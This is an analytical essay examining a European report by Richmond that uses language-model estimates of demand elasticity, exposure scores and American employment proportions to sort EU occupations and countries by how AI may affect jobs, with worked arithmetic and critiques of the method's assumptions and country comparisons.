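How much demand rises when a price falls depends on what limited purchases before. Cheaper maternity care does not lead to more births, and cheaper customs paperwork creates few extra shipments. Richmond expects demand to respond most strongly in work that is discretionary, project-based or deliverable online.

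### Asking a language model about prices

Economists usually estimate elasticity from records of prices and purchases. Nobody has such records for 2,609 occupations, and the work done in many of them isn't sold separately. A state school, for example, doesn't charge for a literature teacher's lessons. Richmond has a language model estimate elasticity instead.

Richmond explains the procedure most fully in the American report. For each occupation, she compiled a profile from O*NET with the title, description, tasks and work activities. The model had to identify what the occupation produces, such as legal advice or restaurant service. It then had to estimate how much more of this people, firms and governments would want over the next two to three years if the customer's price fell by 10% because production had become cheaper, with quality and scope unchanged. The main text gives the model as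 GPT-5.4, but the appendix on elasticity gives it as GPT-5.4-mini.

Under the instructions, the model also had to give a higher elasticity where a lower price would bring in new buyers, more frequent use or more customization. It had to give a lower one where something other than price fixes the quantity, such as an emergency, a legal mandate, a public budget or an unavoidable caseload.

Richmond adapted this procedure to ESCO occupations and European purchasing conditions. The estimates leave out AI exposure, licensing, the supply of workers, human necessity and whether technology could replace the worker. She did not blend them with the American scores or adjust them to produce particular shares for the four groups.

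The median elasticity across European occupations (not across workers) is about 0.7, so a 10% price cut would raise purchases by about 7% in the median occupation. Richmond concludes that this typical response would not fully offset the labour saved, and that stronger growth is concentrated in occupations with an elasticity of 1 or more.

A separate procedure estimates the direct and scale effects of a 10% productivity gain in AI-exposed tasks. Richmond includes faster delivery, better quality, wider access and new uses in the scale effect, along with the response to price.

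The sorting rule uses only the net effect, the sum of the two. In the American report, Richmond describes demand elasticity as one of the inputs to the net effect, but she publishes no formula that turns an elasticity into a scale effect. Readers therefore can't check whether the two sets of European estimates agree.

### From a productivity gain to a change in jobs

A simplified example makes the arithmetic visible. It is not Richmond's own calculation. Take an occupation in which 60% of work time is exposed, and suppose that AI makes the exposed tasks 10% more productive. Work that took 100 hours now takes:

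40 + 60 ÷ 1.10 = 94.5 hours

Labour per unit of output falls by about 5.5%, which is the direct effect. If labour is the only cost and employers pass the whole saving on to customers, the price also falls by 5.5%. With an elasticity of 0.7, purchases rise by 3.8% and employment falls by about 1.6%. With an elasticity of 1.3, purchases rise by 7.1% and employment grows by about 1.6%.

However, most firms also pay for premises, equipment and materials, and AI may not make those any cheaper. If labour accounts for 60% of costs, a 5.5% saving in labour lowers the price by only 3.3%. Even with an elasticity of 1.3, employment then falls by about 1.2%. It falls further if the employer keeps half the saving as profit.

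| Elasticity | Labour's share of costs | Share of saving passed on | Fall in price | Direct effect | Scale effect | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% | 5.5% | −5.5% | +3.8% | −1.6% |
| 1.3 | 100% | 100% | 5.5% | −5.5% | +7.1% | +1.6% |
| 1.3 | 60% | 100% | 3.3% | −5.5% | +4.3% | −1.2% |
| 1.3 | 60% | 50% | 1.6% | −5.5% | +2.1% | −3.3% |

The net column adds unrounded figures, so it can differ by 0.1 from the sum of the rounded ones.

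The same reasoning gives the elasticity at which employment stays level. Let *d* be the labour saved per unit, *s* labour's share of costs, *p* the share of the saving that reaches customers, and *e* the elasticity. The price falls by *s* × *p* × *d*, and purchases rise by *e* times that amount. The net effect is therefore:

−*d* + *e* × *s* × *p* × *d* = *d* × (*e* × *s* × *p* − 1)

This is zero when *e* = 1 ÷ (*s* × *p*). The break-even elasticity is 1 if labour is the only cost and customers get the whole saving. It rises to 1.67 if labour is 60% of costs, and to 3.33 if customers also get only half the saving.

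The break-even formula does not depend on *d*, the amount of labour saved. In this simple model, higher exposure makes the effect on employment larger but cannot change a loss into a gain. That supports Richmond's decision to look beyond exposure, since employment can rise in one occupation and fall in another that is equally exposed.

The formula also suggests that an elasticity of 1 may be too low for employment to grow. The scale on the American chart of elasticities ends at 1.8, so few occupations could exceed a break-even point of 1.67 through lower prices alone. For 12% of European employment to be in occupations that may grow, the model must rest on the assumption that most savings reach customers, or that quality, speed and new uses add a good deal of demand. Richmond has no data on how much of the savings customers receive, and describes the resulting employment effects as structured,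 model-based priors, meaning reasoned starting estimates.

### The sorting rule

Richmond sorts occupations by exposure first, then by net effect, then by human necessity. Occupations below the 50% exposure cutoff go in the group facing less immediate change, whatever their other scores. Exposed occupations with a positive net effect go in the group that may grow, whether or not they need a person. The rest are "likely to reorganize" if they have high human necessity or an estimated decline of no more than 0.5%. Otherwise, they have higher automation potential.

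Three invented occupations show how this works. Each has 70% exposure, labour as its only cost and full pass-through to prices, so a 10% productivity gain has the same direct effect in all three, −6.4%.

| Invented occupation | Elasticity | Net effect | Human necessity | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant adviser | 1.10 | +0.6% | Low | May grow with AI |
| Claims clerk | 0.95 | −0.3% | Low | Likely to reorganize |
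| Licensed valuer | 0.50 | −3.2% | High | Likely to reorganize |

The claims clerk and the licensed valuer are in the same group for unrelated reasons. The valuer's licence keeps a person in the job despite a sizeable expected decline. Nothing requires a human clerk, but the clerk's expected decline is in the −0.5% to 0% band, which Richmond considers small and ambiguous.

Small changes in the clerk's elasticity can move the occupation to a different group. At 0.90 the net effect is −0.6% and the occupation has higher automation potential, while at 1.05 the net effect is +0.3% and the occupation may grow. Placing the clerk reliably would require an estimate accurate to within a few hundredths, and a language model's guess about demand over the next two to three years is unlikely to be that accurate.

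The order of the groups reflects how easily employers could do without a person altogether, not expected job losses. A clerk with a decline of 0.6% is in the group with the most worrying name, while the valuer, with a decline five times as large, is not.

A band for ambiguous results is sensible when the estimates are this rough, but this one covers only small declines. An occupation with a gain of 0.3% counts as growing, even though one with a decline of 0.3% is treated as ambiguous. The band therefore shrinks the automation group but not the growth group.

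The band also depends on the size of the productivity gain. If the clerk's exposed tasks became 20% more productive instead of 10%, the net effect would almost double to −0.6%, and the clerk would move to higher automation potential even with the same elasticity. Richmond gives no reason for choosing 0.5% as the limit.

The band includes −0.5% but excludes 0%, and all remaining occupations with low human necessity and no positive effect go to higher automation potential. Read literally, her wording therefore places an occupation with no expected change in employment under more automation pressure than one with an expected decline of 0.4%. This is probably an oversight, but it could affect real cases if the model often returns round numbers.

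Customer service representatives may be close to this boundary. Richmond rates demand for their work as unit elastic, so the net effect would be zero if labour were the only cost and customers received the whole saving. She still places them under greater automation pressure, which means her estimate must be either exactly zero or below −0.5%. A loss is plausible because call centres have other costs and may not pass on all their savings.

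### Where the estimates point to no growth

The 14% of EU employment with higher automation potential and the 27% that is likely to reorganize add up to 41%, or about 85 million people. These people work in highly exposed occupations for which the estimated net effect is not positive. They outnumber the 12% in highly exposed occupations with a positive estimate by more than three to one.

In the European report, Richmond writes that jobs in the "likely to reorganize" group may see changes to tasks and workflows that do not necessarily eliminate the need for workers. In the American report, she says more directly that employment in this group may decline, while the remaining jobs still need people. The group's name makes this possible decline easy to miss. Looking only at the 14% leaves out about two thirds of the employment for which her method predicts no gain.

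Neither the 14% nor the 41% is a forecast of job losses. The American chart of net effects has a vertical scale of only −4% to +4%, but those effects assume a 10% productivity gain, and AI could raise productivity by much more. If it doubled the speed of the exposed tasks in the 60% example, labour per unit would fall by 30%. With an elasticity of 0.7, the same simple arithmetic would give a net loss of about 9%.

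The share of all employment without an expected gain is probably higher than 41%. The sorting rule does not use the estimated net effects for occupations below the exposure cutoff. With a median elasticity of 0.7, many of these effects are likely to be negative too, though usually smaller because AI affects less of the work.

### Language models as estimators

Richmond models her approach on *GPT as a measurement tool*, a 2026 paper by Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, two of whom did the work at OpenAI. The three built software that prompts a GPT model with the same question about thousands of texts, such as how populist a speech is on a scale from 0 to 100, and records the answers as data.

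The best models matched human labels with a median accuracy of 85% across more than 1,000 classification tasks from over 300 datasets. Asirvatham and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with individual human raters on 23 measures, including the politeness of messages and the state of democracy in different countries. GPT-5 agreed with the human consensus better than a typical rater did on 13 measures, equally well on seven and worse on three.

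These results give some support for using a model to assign the human-necessity labels, which also requires reading a description and choosing a category. They give weaker support for using one to estimate elasticities. Raters can judge a sentence's politeness mostly from the sentence itself, but a job description contains no evidence about how customers reacted to past price changes.

Some of the tests are closer to Richmond's task. Rating democracy, for example, required the model to use its stored knowledge of a country's history, and even the small GPT-5-mini did well. But scholars have written at length about political institutions, and the model had expert ratings to match. Far less research exists on prices for most of the 2,609 occupations.

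Asirvatham and colleagues also tested a model against data other than human opinion. The model gathered online material about consumer habits in American counties, then rated how willing residents were to borrow money. Its ratings tracked local credit scores published after its training ended. This shows that a model can put places in roughly the right order. Richmond also needs the size of each estimate to be about right, because her rule depends on whether the net effect is above or below zero. If every elasticity were 0.2 too high, the occupations would still be ranked correctly, but many would be in the wrong group.

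Direct tests of demand are less encouraging. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023), language models simulated consumers choosing among 40 products at different prices. The resulting demand curves were implausible compared with an experiment on a representative sample of people. Changing the price in the prompt also changed things that should have stayed fixed, such as the simulated consumer's past purchases and the prices of competing products.

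Richmond partly addresses this problem by specifying why the price falls, holding quality and scope constant, and asking the model for an overall estimate instead of having it simulate individual shoppers. Today's models are also much better than those of 2023. But she doesn't mention telling the model to hold competitors' prices or customers' incomes fixed, so it may make different assumptions about them for different occupations.

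It would be useful to measure how much real data the model's guesses could replace. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes counting the human observations a conventional statistical model would need to predict as well as the language model. That number can vary greatly by subject. It may be large in some areas, while in others a small amount of relevant data is enough to outperform the language model.

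*Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) shows how simulated purchases can improve an estimate of demand based on real purchases, even when the simulations are systematically biased. Richmond could similarly collect prices and sales for a few dozen occupations and use them to correct the model's estimates for the others. One of her questions for future research is how much demand and employment change when AI lowers prices, which her elasticities and scale effects are meant to approximate.

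### The comparison with teachers

Richmond compares the American elasticities with published research to show that they are reasonable. Her clearest numerical comparison is for teachers, where she estimates elasticities of −0.3 to −0.45 and cites one of −0.72 from Angerhofer and colleagues, which she attributes to Wisconsin. A negative elasticity means that purchases rise when prices fall. She calls her estimates largely consistent with the literature.

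Angerhofer, Collard-Wexler and Weinberg (2025), in *Oligopsony and Collective Bargaining*, studied how public school districts in Pennsylvania divide a fixed budget between teachers and everything else, including buildings, computers and other staff. They found that when the cost of employing a teacher rises by 1%, a district hires about 0.72% fewer teachers. The estimate ranges from 0.68% to 0.80%, depending on the statistical controls.

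The elasticity that Angerhofer and colleagues estimate therefore describes an employer's demand for workers. They take each district's budget as given, so their result cannot show whether taxpayers would buy more schooling if it became cheaper. Richmond's elasticity describes the public's demand for what workers produce, and she told the model not to estimate demand for the workers themselves.

The two price changes also differ in size. Teachers account for about 30% of school spending in the Pennsylvania data, so a 10% fall in the cost of a teacher makes schooling only about 3% cheaper. Therefore, although −0.72 falls outside Richmond's range, the comparison doesn't show whether her estimates are right or wrong.

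The Pennsylvania figure would make a better check on Richmond's net employment effects. If every teacher became 10% more productive, the effective cost of teaching would fall by about 10%. At an elasticity of 0.72, districts would want about 7.2% more teaching. But each teacher would provide 10% more of it, so districts would need about 2.8% fewer teachers. This simple calculation is consistent with her view that demand for teachers would not grow enough to offset the labour saved.

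The American report also seems inconsistent about home health aides. Richmond lists them among the least elastic occupations and says her estimate of −0.8 matches research by the economists David Autor and David Dorn, who found relatively inelastic demand for manual work. But −0.8 is a much stronger response than her estimates for teachers and slightly stronger than the European median, so either the list or the number appears to be wrong.

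### Tasks that hold up the rest of the job

Even with exact elasticity estimates, the worked example would oversimplify production, because it counts an hour saved on any task the same, as if a job's tasks were separate. Richmond calls this kind of simplification a critical limitation of her framework and cites two recent papers on it.

In *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. The economist Alex Imas makes the same point with everyday jobs in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, arguing that a cook who follows only most of a recipe has not made an acceptable dish.

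When a machine takes over one task, workers can spend the time they save on the tasks that remain. Suppose a job consists of two tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day a worker spends on it, and the quality of the output is the product of the two. A worker who splits the day evenly produces output of quality 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine then does one task at a quality of 0.5, no better than the worker did, the worker can spend the whole day on the other, and the quality of the output doubles to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

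In this setting, automation can raise the value of human work, and Gans and Goldfarb show that workers' income can rise when a firm automates only part of a job. They conclude that exposure indices which add up tasks will overstate displacement when the tasks depend on each other. If they are right, some occupations in the 41% would do better than Richmond's estimates suggest.

The order of tasks also affects how easily a job can be automated. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps that people can do by hand, do with AI's help, or leave entirely to AI in an unbroken chain. Suppose two jobs have ten steps each, six of them exposed to AI. In the first job, the six steps are consecutive, so AI can complete them all and a person can check the result once. In the second, human steps separate them, so work keeps passing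 between the person and AI. If the steps take equally long, both jobs have the same exposure score, but the first is easier to automate.

Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in how AI is already used. AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. Co-author Peyman Shahidi explained to MIT Sloan that a single difficult step can undermine the whole chain. An occupation might therefore change little for years, then change quickly once AI can do that step well. Richmond's smooth 10% gain cannot represent such a jump, so her method could understate the pressure on some jobs as well as overstate it on others.

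It also matters whether AI takes over the easy or the difficult parts of a job. Lund and colleagues describe research by Klein Teeselink and Carey, who studied hundreds of millions of job postings from 39 countries. They separated automation that raises the expertise a job requires from automation that lowers it, and only automation that lowers expertise requirements predicted stagnant wages and job losses. Richmond's exposure scores don't distinguish between the two.

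Software development is an early test of both bottlenecks and demand. Richmond lists software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand in the American report, so cheaper code should lead to much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that AI coding tools produced large gains, but human bottlenecks made the gains in finished releases smaller. Across four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

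This finding is a reason not to assume that more output will find customers. It isn't conclusive for developers, because companies also commission software for their own use that never appears in an app marketplace, and the study covers only the first years of AI coding. But unlike the elasticities, it is based on actual behaviour.

### Would there be more travel agents?

Travel agents' work does not require a person, so their place in the growth group depends on Richmond's estimate that demand responds strongly to lower prices. If the net effect were slightly negative, they would move to the "likely to reorganize" group. If it were below −0.5%, they would join employment agents in the group with higher automation potential. For an occupation that needs a person, a negative estimate can move it no further than "likely to reorganize".

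The high elasticity may come partly from how the method treats travel in general. In the American report, Richmond writes that travel and other discretionary services tend to receive higher estimates. People do take more trips when trips become cheaper, but a travel agent's work is only a small part of the cost. If a holiday costs €1,000, including €100 for the agent, a 10% cut in the agent's price lowers the total by 1%. Even if demand for holidays has an elasticity of 1.5, people would take only 1.5% more of them.

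To gain much more than that, agents would have to win customers who now plan their own trips. They might, especially for complicated journeys, where a traveller may want someone to call when a connection fails. But AI also makes it easier to plan a trip without an agent. Richmond's demand estimates deliberately exclude the possibility that technology replaces the worker, and the residual label means only that nothing requires a person. Neither measure captures customers who stop using agents because a chatbot can plan the trip.

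Online booking is the obvious precedent, since it made trips easier to arrange and let travellers do it themselves. Richmond doesn't compare her estimate with travel agents' employment after booking websites appeared. A fall in the number of agents while people took more trips would count against her growth label, because the additional demand would have bypassed the occupation. A fall alone would be weaker evidence, since other things, such as airline commissions, also affected agencies. A later recovery among agents who plan complex trips would support her view that cheaper advice can attract new customers. Without such a comparison, the case for growth depends on the model's estimate that demand is elastic.

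## Turning occupations into shares for the EU and each country

Calculating the share of employment in each of the sorting rule's groups requires a count of the people in each occupation, but Eurostat counts them only by ISCO two-digit group. Richmond uses the same American employment data to fill in the missing detail for all 27 member states.

### American proportions inside European totals

She starts with the number of people who worked in each O*NET occupation in the United States in 2024. She divides each occupation's workers among the ESCO occupations that the crosswalk links to it, in proportion to the match weights. Suppose an American occupation has 90,000 workers and two European counterparts, an exact match (weight 1.00) and a close match (weight 0.80). The exact match receives 50,000 workers and the close match 40,000. A European occupation with several American counterparts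 receives some workers from each.

Richmond then drops the American headcounts and keeps only the proportions within each ISCO two-digit group. If occupations with higher automation potential received 30% of the American workers in a group, she assumes that 30% of that group's workers in every member state have such jobs. Where no American link exists, she gives the occupations in the group equal weights. For each transition group, the national share is a sum over all the ISCO groups:

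national share = Σ (ISCO group's share of national employment × transition group's share of that ISCO group)

Only the first factor varies between countries, and it comes from a large official survey. The second factor is weaker because the crosswalk is meant to match job descriptions, not to count workers. If ESCO has two titles for work that O*NET treats as one occupation, the calculation assigns some of the first title's workers to the second, even if hardly any Europeans hold the second title.

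European proportions exist for some groups. Among general and keyboard clerks, about 60% are general office clerks, 35% are secretaries and 3% are keyboard operators, according to Cedefop's *Office clerks* (2023). Richmond's fill uses American proportions, which would distort the results if secretaries and general clerks belong to different transition groups. But the group makes up only a little over 4% of EU employment, so misplacing a tenth of its workers would change the EU shares by about 0.4 of a percentage point.

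Errors of this kind can occur in every group, and they may add up or cancel out. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used similar two-digit data to estimate AI exposure in 141 countries. They suspect that differences between the jobs inside a broad group may matter more than differences in how people do the same job in different countries.

### An example with two groups and two countries

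This table uses a hypothetical economy with only two ISCO groups, office clerks and builders. The first two rows give invented transition shares for each group, and the last two give the results for two countries that employ the two groups in different proportions.

| | Higher automation potential | Likely to reorganize | May grow with AI | Less immediate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks, any country | 60% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
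| Builders, any country | 0% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Country A: 30% clerks, 70% builders | 18% | 11% | 5% | 66% |
| Country B: 60% clerks, 40% builders | 36% | 17% | 5% | 42% |

Country A's share with higher automation potential is 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 0% = 18%. Country B has twice as many clerks, so its share is twice as large.

Suppose Country B has a law requiring a qualified clerk to approve every official document. Its clerks would be harder to replace than Country A's, but its row would stay the same because clerks have the same 60% in every country. Two countries' rows can differ only if their occupational mixes differ, so if half of Country B's clerks became builders, its row would match Country A's exactly, with or without the law.

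### The check on Finnish data

Richmond tested the American fill in one country, Finland. Statistics Finland publishes employment for the 436 four-digit categories of ISCO, which contain about six ESCO occupations each, compared with about 60 in each two-digit group. She replaced her modelled proportions with the Finnish ones for 2023, kept the totals for the two-digit groups, and used the model only to divide workers within the four-digit categories. None of the four transition shares changed by more than 0.85 percentage points.

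Finland had about 2.6 million workers in 2025, according to *Beschäftigungsstruktur*, a table from Austria's Federal Economic Chamber (WKO), so 0.85 percentage points is roughly 22,000 people. That is a small change for such a crude substitution, and good evidence that the American proportions introduce little error into the Finnish totals. They could still be wrong for individual occupations, since an overcount in one job can offset an undercount in another with the same label.

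Finland may also be an easy case. The 0.85 points don't apply to countries whose broad groups contain a very different mix of jobs from America's, and those countries could show larger changes. Richmond's published shares for Finland and Slovenia differ by only one point in three of the four columns, too little to tell the two countries apart with any confidence.

The Finnish check cannot show whether the labels are right, because she used the same ones before and after, and wrong labels could have produced equally stable shares. Changing labels can also affect the shares much more than changing weights. If all general and keyboard clerks now count as having higher automation potential, moving them to "likely to reorganize" would take about four percentage points off the EU's 14%, nearly five times the largest change in the Finnish check.

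### One set of labels for every country

The Finnish exercise also leaves open whether an occupation should get the same label in Greece as in Sweden. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) examined part of this question. Its authors used a language model to classify 18,797 tasks in 124 economies by whether current technology, including AI, could feasibly take over or reduce the work in local conditions. They then ranked each country's occupations by exposure and compared the ranking with that of the US. The median correlation was 0.95 among high-income countries and 0.76 among low-income ones.

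The level of exposure was similar too. In high-income countries, only 6.7% of classifications changed from exposed under American conditions to unexposed under local ones, compared with 43.2% in low-income countries. Differences specific to one occupation in one country accounted for 7.3% of the variation in exposure. Since EU members are rich by world standards, a common exposure score is a tolerable simplification for most of them.

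Using the same labels in every country still loses some information. When Garg and colleagues added country-specific AI scores to fixed ones, they predicted firms' AI use better in 19 of the 23 countries they tested with Eurostat data. Their results concern exposure, which Richmond considers the most transferable measure. Her labels also depend on human necessity and demand, which national licensing rules and public budgets can affect directly.

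### Results for ten countries

The last column is the sum of "likely to reorganize" and "higher automation potential". It gives the share of workers in highly exposed occupations where Richmond expects no employment gain.

| | Less immediate change | Likely to reorganize | May grow with AI | Higher automation potential | Exposed, no expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 47% | 27% | 12% | 14% | 41% |
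| France | 45% | 29% | 13% | 13% | 42% |
| Germany | 44% | 27% | 12% | 17% | 44% |
| Greece | 47% | 23% | 13% | 17% | 40% |
| Italy | 51% | 24% | 10% | 16% | 40% |
| Latvia | 48% | 30% | 13% | 9% | 39% |
| Luxembourg | 25% | 41% | 22% | 13% | 54% |
| Netherlands | 40% | 32% | 16% | 13% | 45% |
| Poland | 45% | 29% | 14% | 12% | 41% |
| Romania | 59% | 20% | 11% | 10% | 30% |
| Sweden | 41% | 33% | 16% | 10% | 43% |

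Across the 27 member states, the group facing less immediate change ranges from 24.9% in Luxembourg to 58.8% in Romania. The group likely to reorganize ranges from 20.3% in Romania to 40.7% in Luxembourg. The share with higher automation potential varies much less, from 8.7% to 16.9%. France and Poland are close to the EU figures in every column.

### Manual work and office work

Richmond attributes the differences to occupational structure but doesn't publish each ISCO group's transition shares, so readers can't calculate how much each kind of work contributes to them. Other employment data point to the likely causes.

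Manual work seems to explain much of the first column. Few manual jobs reach the 50% exposure cutoff, so countries with many of them should have more workers facing less immediate change. The closest figures in WKO's table are the shares of people who worked in agriculture and production in 2025:

| | Agriculture and production | Less immediate change |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 8.5% | 25% |
| Netherlands | 15.7% | 40% |
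| France | 22.3% | 45% |
| Greece | 25.5% | 47% |
| Germany | 27.1% | 44% |
| Latvia | 28.5% | 48% |
| Italy | 30.1% | 51% |

The two columns rise together except in Germany. The figures cover sectors, not occupations, which may explain the exception. A German car maker counts as production, but it also employs accountants, buyers and secretaries. Cedefop reports that 12% of the EU's office clerks work in manufacturing. Manual work also exists outside both sectors, for example in hotels and restaurants, which are the largest source of jobs in Greece according to data.europa.eu's *Work Across the EU*.

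Manual work cannot also explain the automation column. Latvia has a larger share of workers in agriculture and production than Germany, but only about half Germany's share of workers in jobs with higher automation potential. Italy has less exposed work than Sweden but a larger automation share. The countries differ in the kind of exposed work they have. In Germany, Greece and Italy, about three in ten workers in highly exposed occupations are in the automation group, compared with about one in six in Latvia, Luxembourg and Sweden.

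Clerical jobs are probably one reason. They are often highly exposed, require no licence and have little scope for extra demand. Cedefop found that office clerks made up a larger share of employment in Italy, Greece and Belgium than in other member states in 2021. Italy and Greece are near the top for higher automation potential, as this would predict, but Belgium is slightly below the EU average at 13%, so other exposed jobs must matter too.

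Women held 79% of the EU's office clerk jobs in 2021, so the automation group may contain more women than men. Richmond uses only the combined totals for both sexes, but she could estimate this with the same method because Eurostat counts women and men separately in each ISCO group, according to EIGE's listing. Murugan and colleagues estimated exposure separately for each sex and found that women were more exposed than men in 126 of 138 countries, mainly because more of them work in white-collar and sales jobs.

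### Luxembourg and professional work

In Luxembourg, 22% of workers are in occupations that may grow with AI, almost twice the EU's 12%. About half of this gap arises because three quarters of Luxembourg's workers are in highly exposed occupations, compared with 53% in the EU. If its exposed jobs were split among the three groups in the same proportions as the EU's, about 17% of all its workers would be in the growth group. The other five percentage points arise because a larger share of its exposed jobs are in that group.

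Finance is the obvious source of Luxembourg's high exposure. Murugan and colleagues estimate that Luxembourg is the most exposed of the 141 countries. Business and administration professionals and associate professionals account for 38.7% of its exposure, and legal, social and cultural professionals for another 10%. The exposure scores come from the ILO, not O*NET, and ILO researchers started with Polish task descriptions and ratings by workers. Luxembourg's high exposure therefore doesn't depend on the American scores that Richmond uses, though its growth share does depend on her demand estimates.

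The share of white-collar workers explains 91% of the variation in exposure between the 141 countries, or 96% if sales workers count as white-collar. But a country with many professionals won't necessarily have a large growth group, because Richmond also expects many professional jobs to reorganize.

Workers in information and communications technology (ICT) illustrate this. Sweden had the EU's highest share of ICT specialists in 2025, at 8.9%, followed by Luxembourg and Finland, while Greece, Romania and Italy had the lowest, according to Digital Watch's *EU ICT workforce grows to 10.45 million in 2025, Eurostat says*. Sweden and Luxembourg also have the highest shares for growth, and Romania and Italy have low ones, but Finland and Greece both have 13% despite being near opposite ends of the ICT ranking.

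These positions can change even if AI doesn't, because countries' mix of occupations changes. Eurofound's *Structural change in EU labour markets* (2025) reports that professionals' share of employment rose from 11% in 1995 to 22% in 2023 in the 12 member states with data for the whole period. In 2023 Cedefop expected the EU to have about 720,000 fewer office clerks by 2035, but Latvia and Romania to have more. If that happens and clerical jobs keep their labels, Latvia and Romania, which now have low automation shares, could move closer to the EU average.

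### How the ranking depends on the column

Richmond picks out Luxembourg, Sweden and the Netherlands for their growth shares, and Germany, Greece and Italy for their high automation shares. Of the latter three, only Germany still ranks near the top when "likely to reorganize" is included, so the two groups are not a reliable guide to likely winners and losers.

Germany has 17% of its workers in occupations with higher automation potential, and Sweden has 10%. Adding the reorganization group brings the shares to 44% and 43%, a difference that could be due to rounding alone. Sweden's larger reorganization group, where employment may also decline, nearly offsets its smaller automation share.

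Luxembourg, which ranks first for growth, also ranks first on the combined measure, at 54%, followed by the Netherlands at 45%. Greece and Italy, both in the top three for automation, are slightly below the EU's 41%. The same countries can therefore look like the most or the least favourable cases, depending on whether a reader cares about new demand, jobs that need no person, or all exposed work without an expected gain.

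Romania would rank best on the combined measure, at 30%, because so many of its jobs are below the exposure cutoff. But its growth share is below the EU average, and an economy with little exposed work also has less work that current AI can make more productive.

Percentages also don't show the size of each workforce. Based on WKO's totals, Germany's 17% is about 7.2 million people, roughly a quarter of all EU workers in the automation group, while Greece's 17% is about 740,000. Germany also has around 5.1 million workers in occupations that may grow, about 70 times as many as Luxembourg. An EU fund that spent the same amount on each worker with higher automation potential would spend far more in Germany than in Greece.

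### Why the figures don't rank readiness

Journalists and officials may be too quick to treat a high growth share as a sign that a country is well prepared. Schaefer describes Luxembourg, Sweden and the Netherlands as highly digitized economies with more jobs that could grow. He later suggests that countries like Italy, with lower digital adoption and higher automation risks, may struggle most to prepare their workers.

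Richmond's calculation has no input for digital skills, training budgets or how many firms use AI, so her shares add little to the argument that low digital adoption makes preparation harder. That argument may well be right, and Schaefer cites separate figures on how many workers use AI. Italy's automation share is high because of the jobs Italians do, and building a better retraining system would not itself change it. Richmond warns that the figures do not rank countries by readiness or institutional quality, and that small differences between countries should be treated with caution.

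The warning is easy to miss, partly because the document discusses institutions so prominently elsewhere. Richmond writes in the introduction that institutions determine much of how AI capability affects work, wages and employment, and in the conclusion she stresses licensing, public budgets and statutory duties. In the subtitle of its web summary, OpenAI writes that Europe's mix of "occupations and institutions" can shape the effects of AI. A reader who then sees a table of 27 countries could reasonably expect it to account for national institutions.

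Rules and services affect her results only through the labels, which she assigned once for the whole EU. European rules on nursing, for example, can affect how she classifies nurses, and therefore the EU average, but nurses have the same label in every member state. This limits how much the country table can help with the national readiness plans she recommends, since a government also needs to know how its own rules and services would affect workers.

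National institutions indirectly influence the shares, because they help determine which jobs exist. Health and social care is the largest employment sector in much of northern and western Europe, which data.europa.eu links to strong public services. A country's shares in Richmond's table change if its government hires more care workers, but not if it changes which tasks those workers may delegate to AI.

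The differences this method leaves out could be large. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that AI adoption still varied significantly between 35 European countries after accounting for job content and industry. Regulation of the same work can also differ between countries. For instance, Germany and Sweden have different rules on legal advice, but these don't contribute to the gap between Germany's 17% and Sweden's 10%.

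## Comparing the European results with the American ones

The European and American economies differ in what people do for a living, but their shares in Richmond's four groups are close.

| | United States | EU | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk (US) or potential (EU) | 18% | 14% | −4 |
| Likely to reorganize | 24% | 27% | +3 |
| May grow with AI | 12% | 12% | 0 |
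| Less immediate change | 46% | 47% | +1 |

The first two rows contain the highly exposed jobs for which Richmond expects no gain in employment. They add up to 42% in the United States and 41% in the EU, but she gives the automation label to 43% of these jobs in the United States and 34% in the EU.

Four percentage points of European employment is about 8 million people. Because of rounding, the true gap could be from three to five points. The American report also gives the reorganization share as 24% in some places and 25% in another.

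Differences in method can easily produce a gap of this size. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compared seven sets of predictions about which occupations AI will affect, and found that they differed markedly because researchers made different assumptions. Richmond changed several of her assumptions between April and June.

### What changed in the method

| Step | American report | European report |
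|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 921 from O*NET | 2,609 from ESCO, of which 2,473 have exposure scores |
| Employment | Counts for 2024 by detailed occupation | Counts for 2025 by ISCO two-digit group, filled in with American proportions |
| Exposure cutoff | About 15 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks to which AI strongly applies | 50% total technical exposure |
| Human necessity | Estimated from American job titles and descriptions | Estimated again from ESCO descriptions and European institutions |
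| Demand | Estimated from O*NET profiles | Estimated again for European purchasers |
| Small expected loss, no need for a person | Higher automation risk | Likely to reorganize, if the loss is at most 0.5% |

The two cutoffs measure different things. The American cutoff is 15 hours, or 37.5% of a 40-hour week, although the chart calls it a "half-week cutoff". It counts only tasks that are "strongly AI-applicable", a term Richmond does not define. The European cutoff counts every exposed task, including those that need added software.

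If AI strongly applies to 30% of a job's time and weakly to another 30%, the job falls below the American cutoff but above the European one, with 60%. A job with 40% strong and 5% weak exposure falls above the American cutoff but below the European one, with 45%. Scores also depend on who rates the tasks. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* lists theoretical scores for sales representatives in wholesale and manufacturing that range from about 30%, which is below both cutoffs, to about 62%, which is above both.

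Still, the new cutoff probably had little effect on the overall comparison, since Richmond chose it to preserve the American division, and the shares facing less immediate change were 46% and 47%.

The two head counts also seem to cover different groups of workers. Richmond writes that her American occupations cover 153.7 million jobs, or 99.7% of employment. That implies a total of about 154 million, close to the official count of wage and salary jobs, which leaves out the self-employed. Eurostat's figures include the self-employed. If Richmond used the American wage and salary count, self-employed farmers and builders add to Europe's "less immediate change" group but are missing from the American figures.

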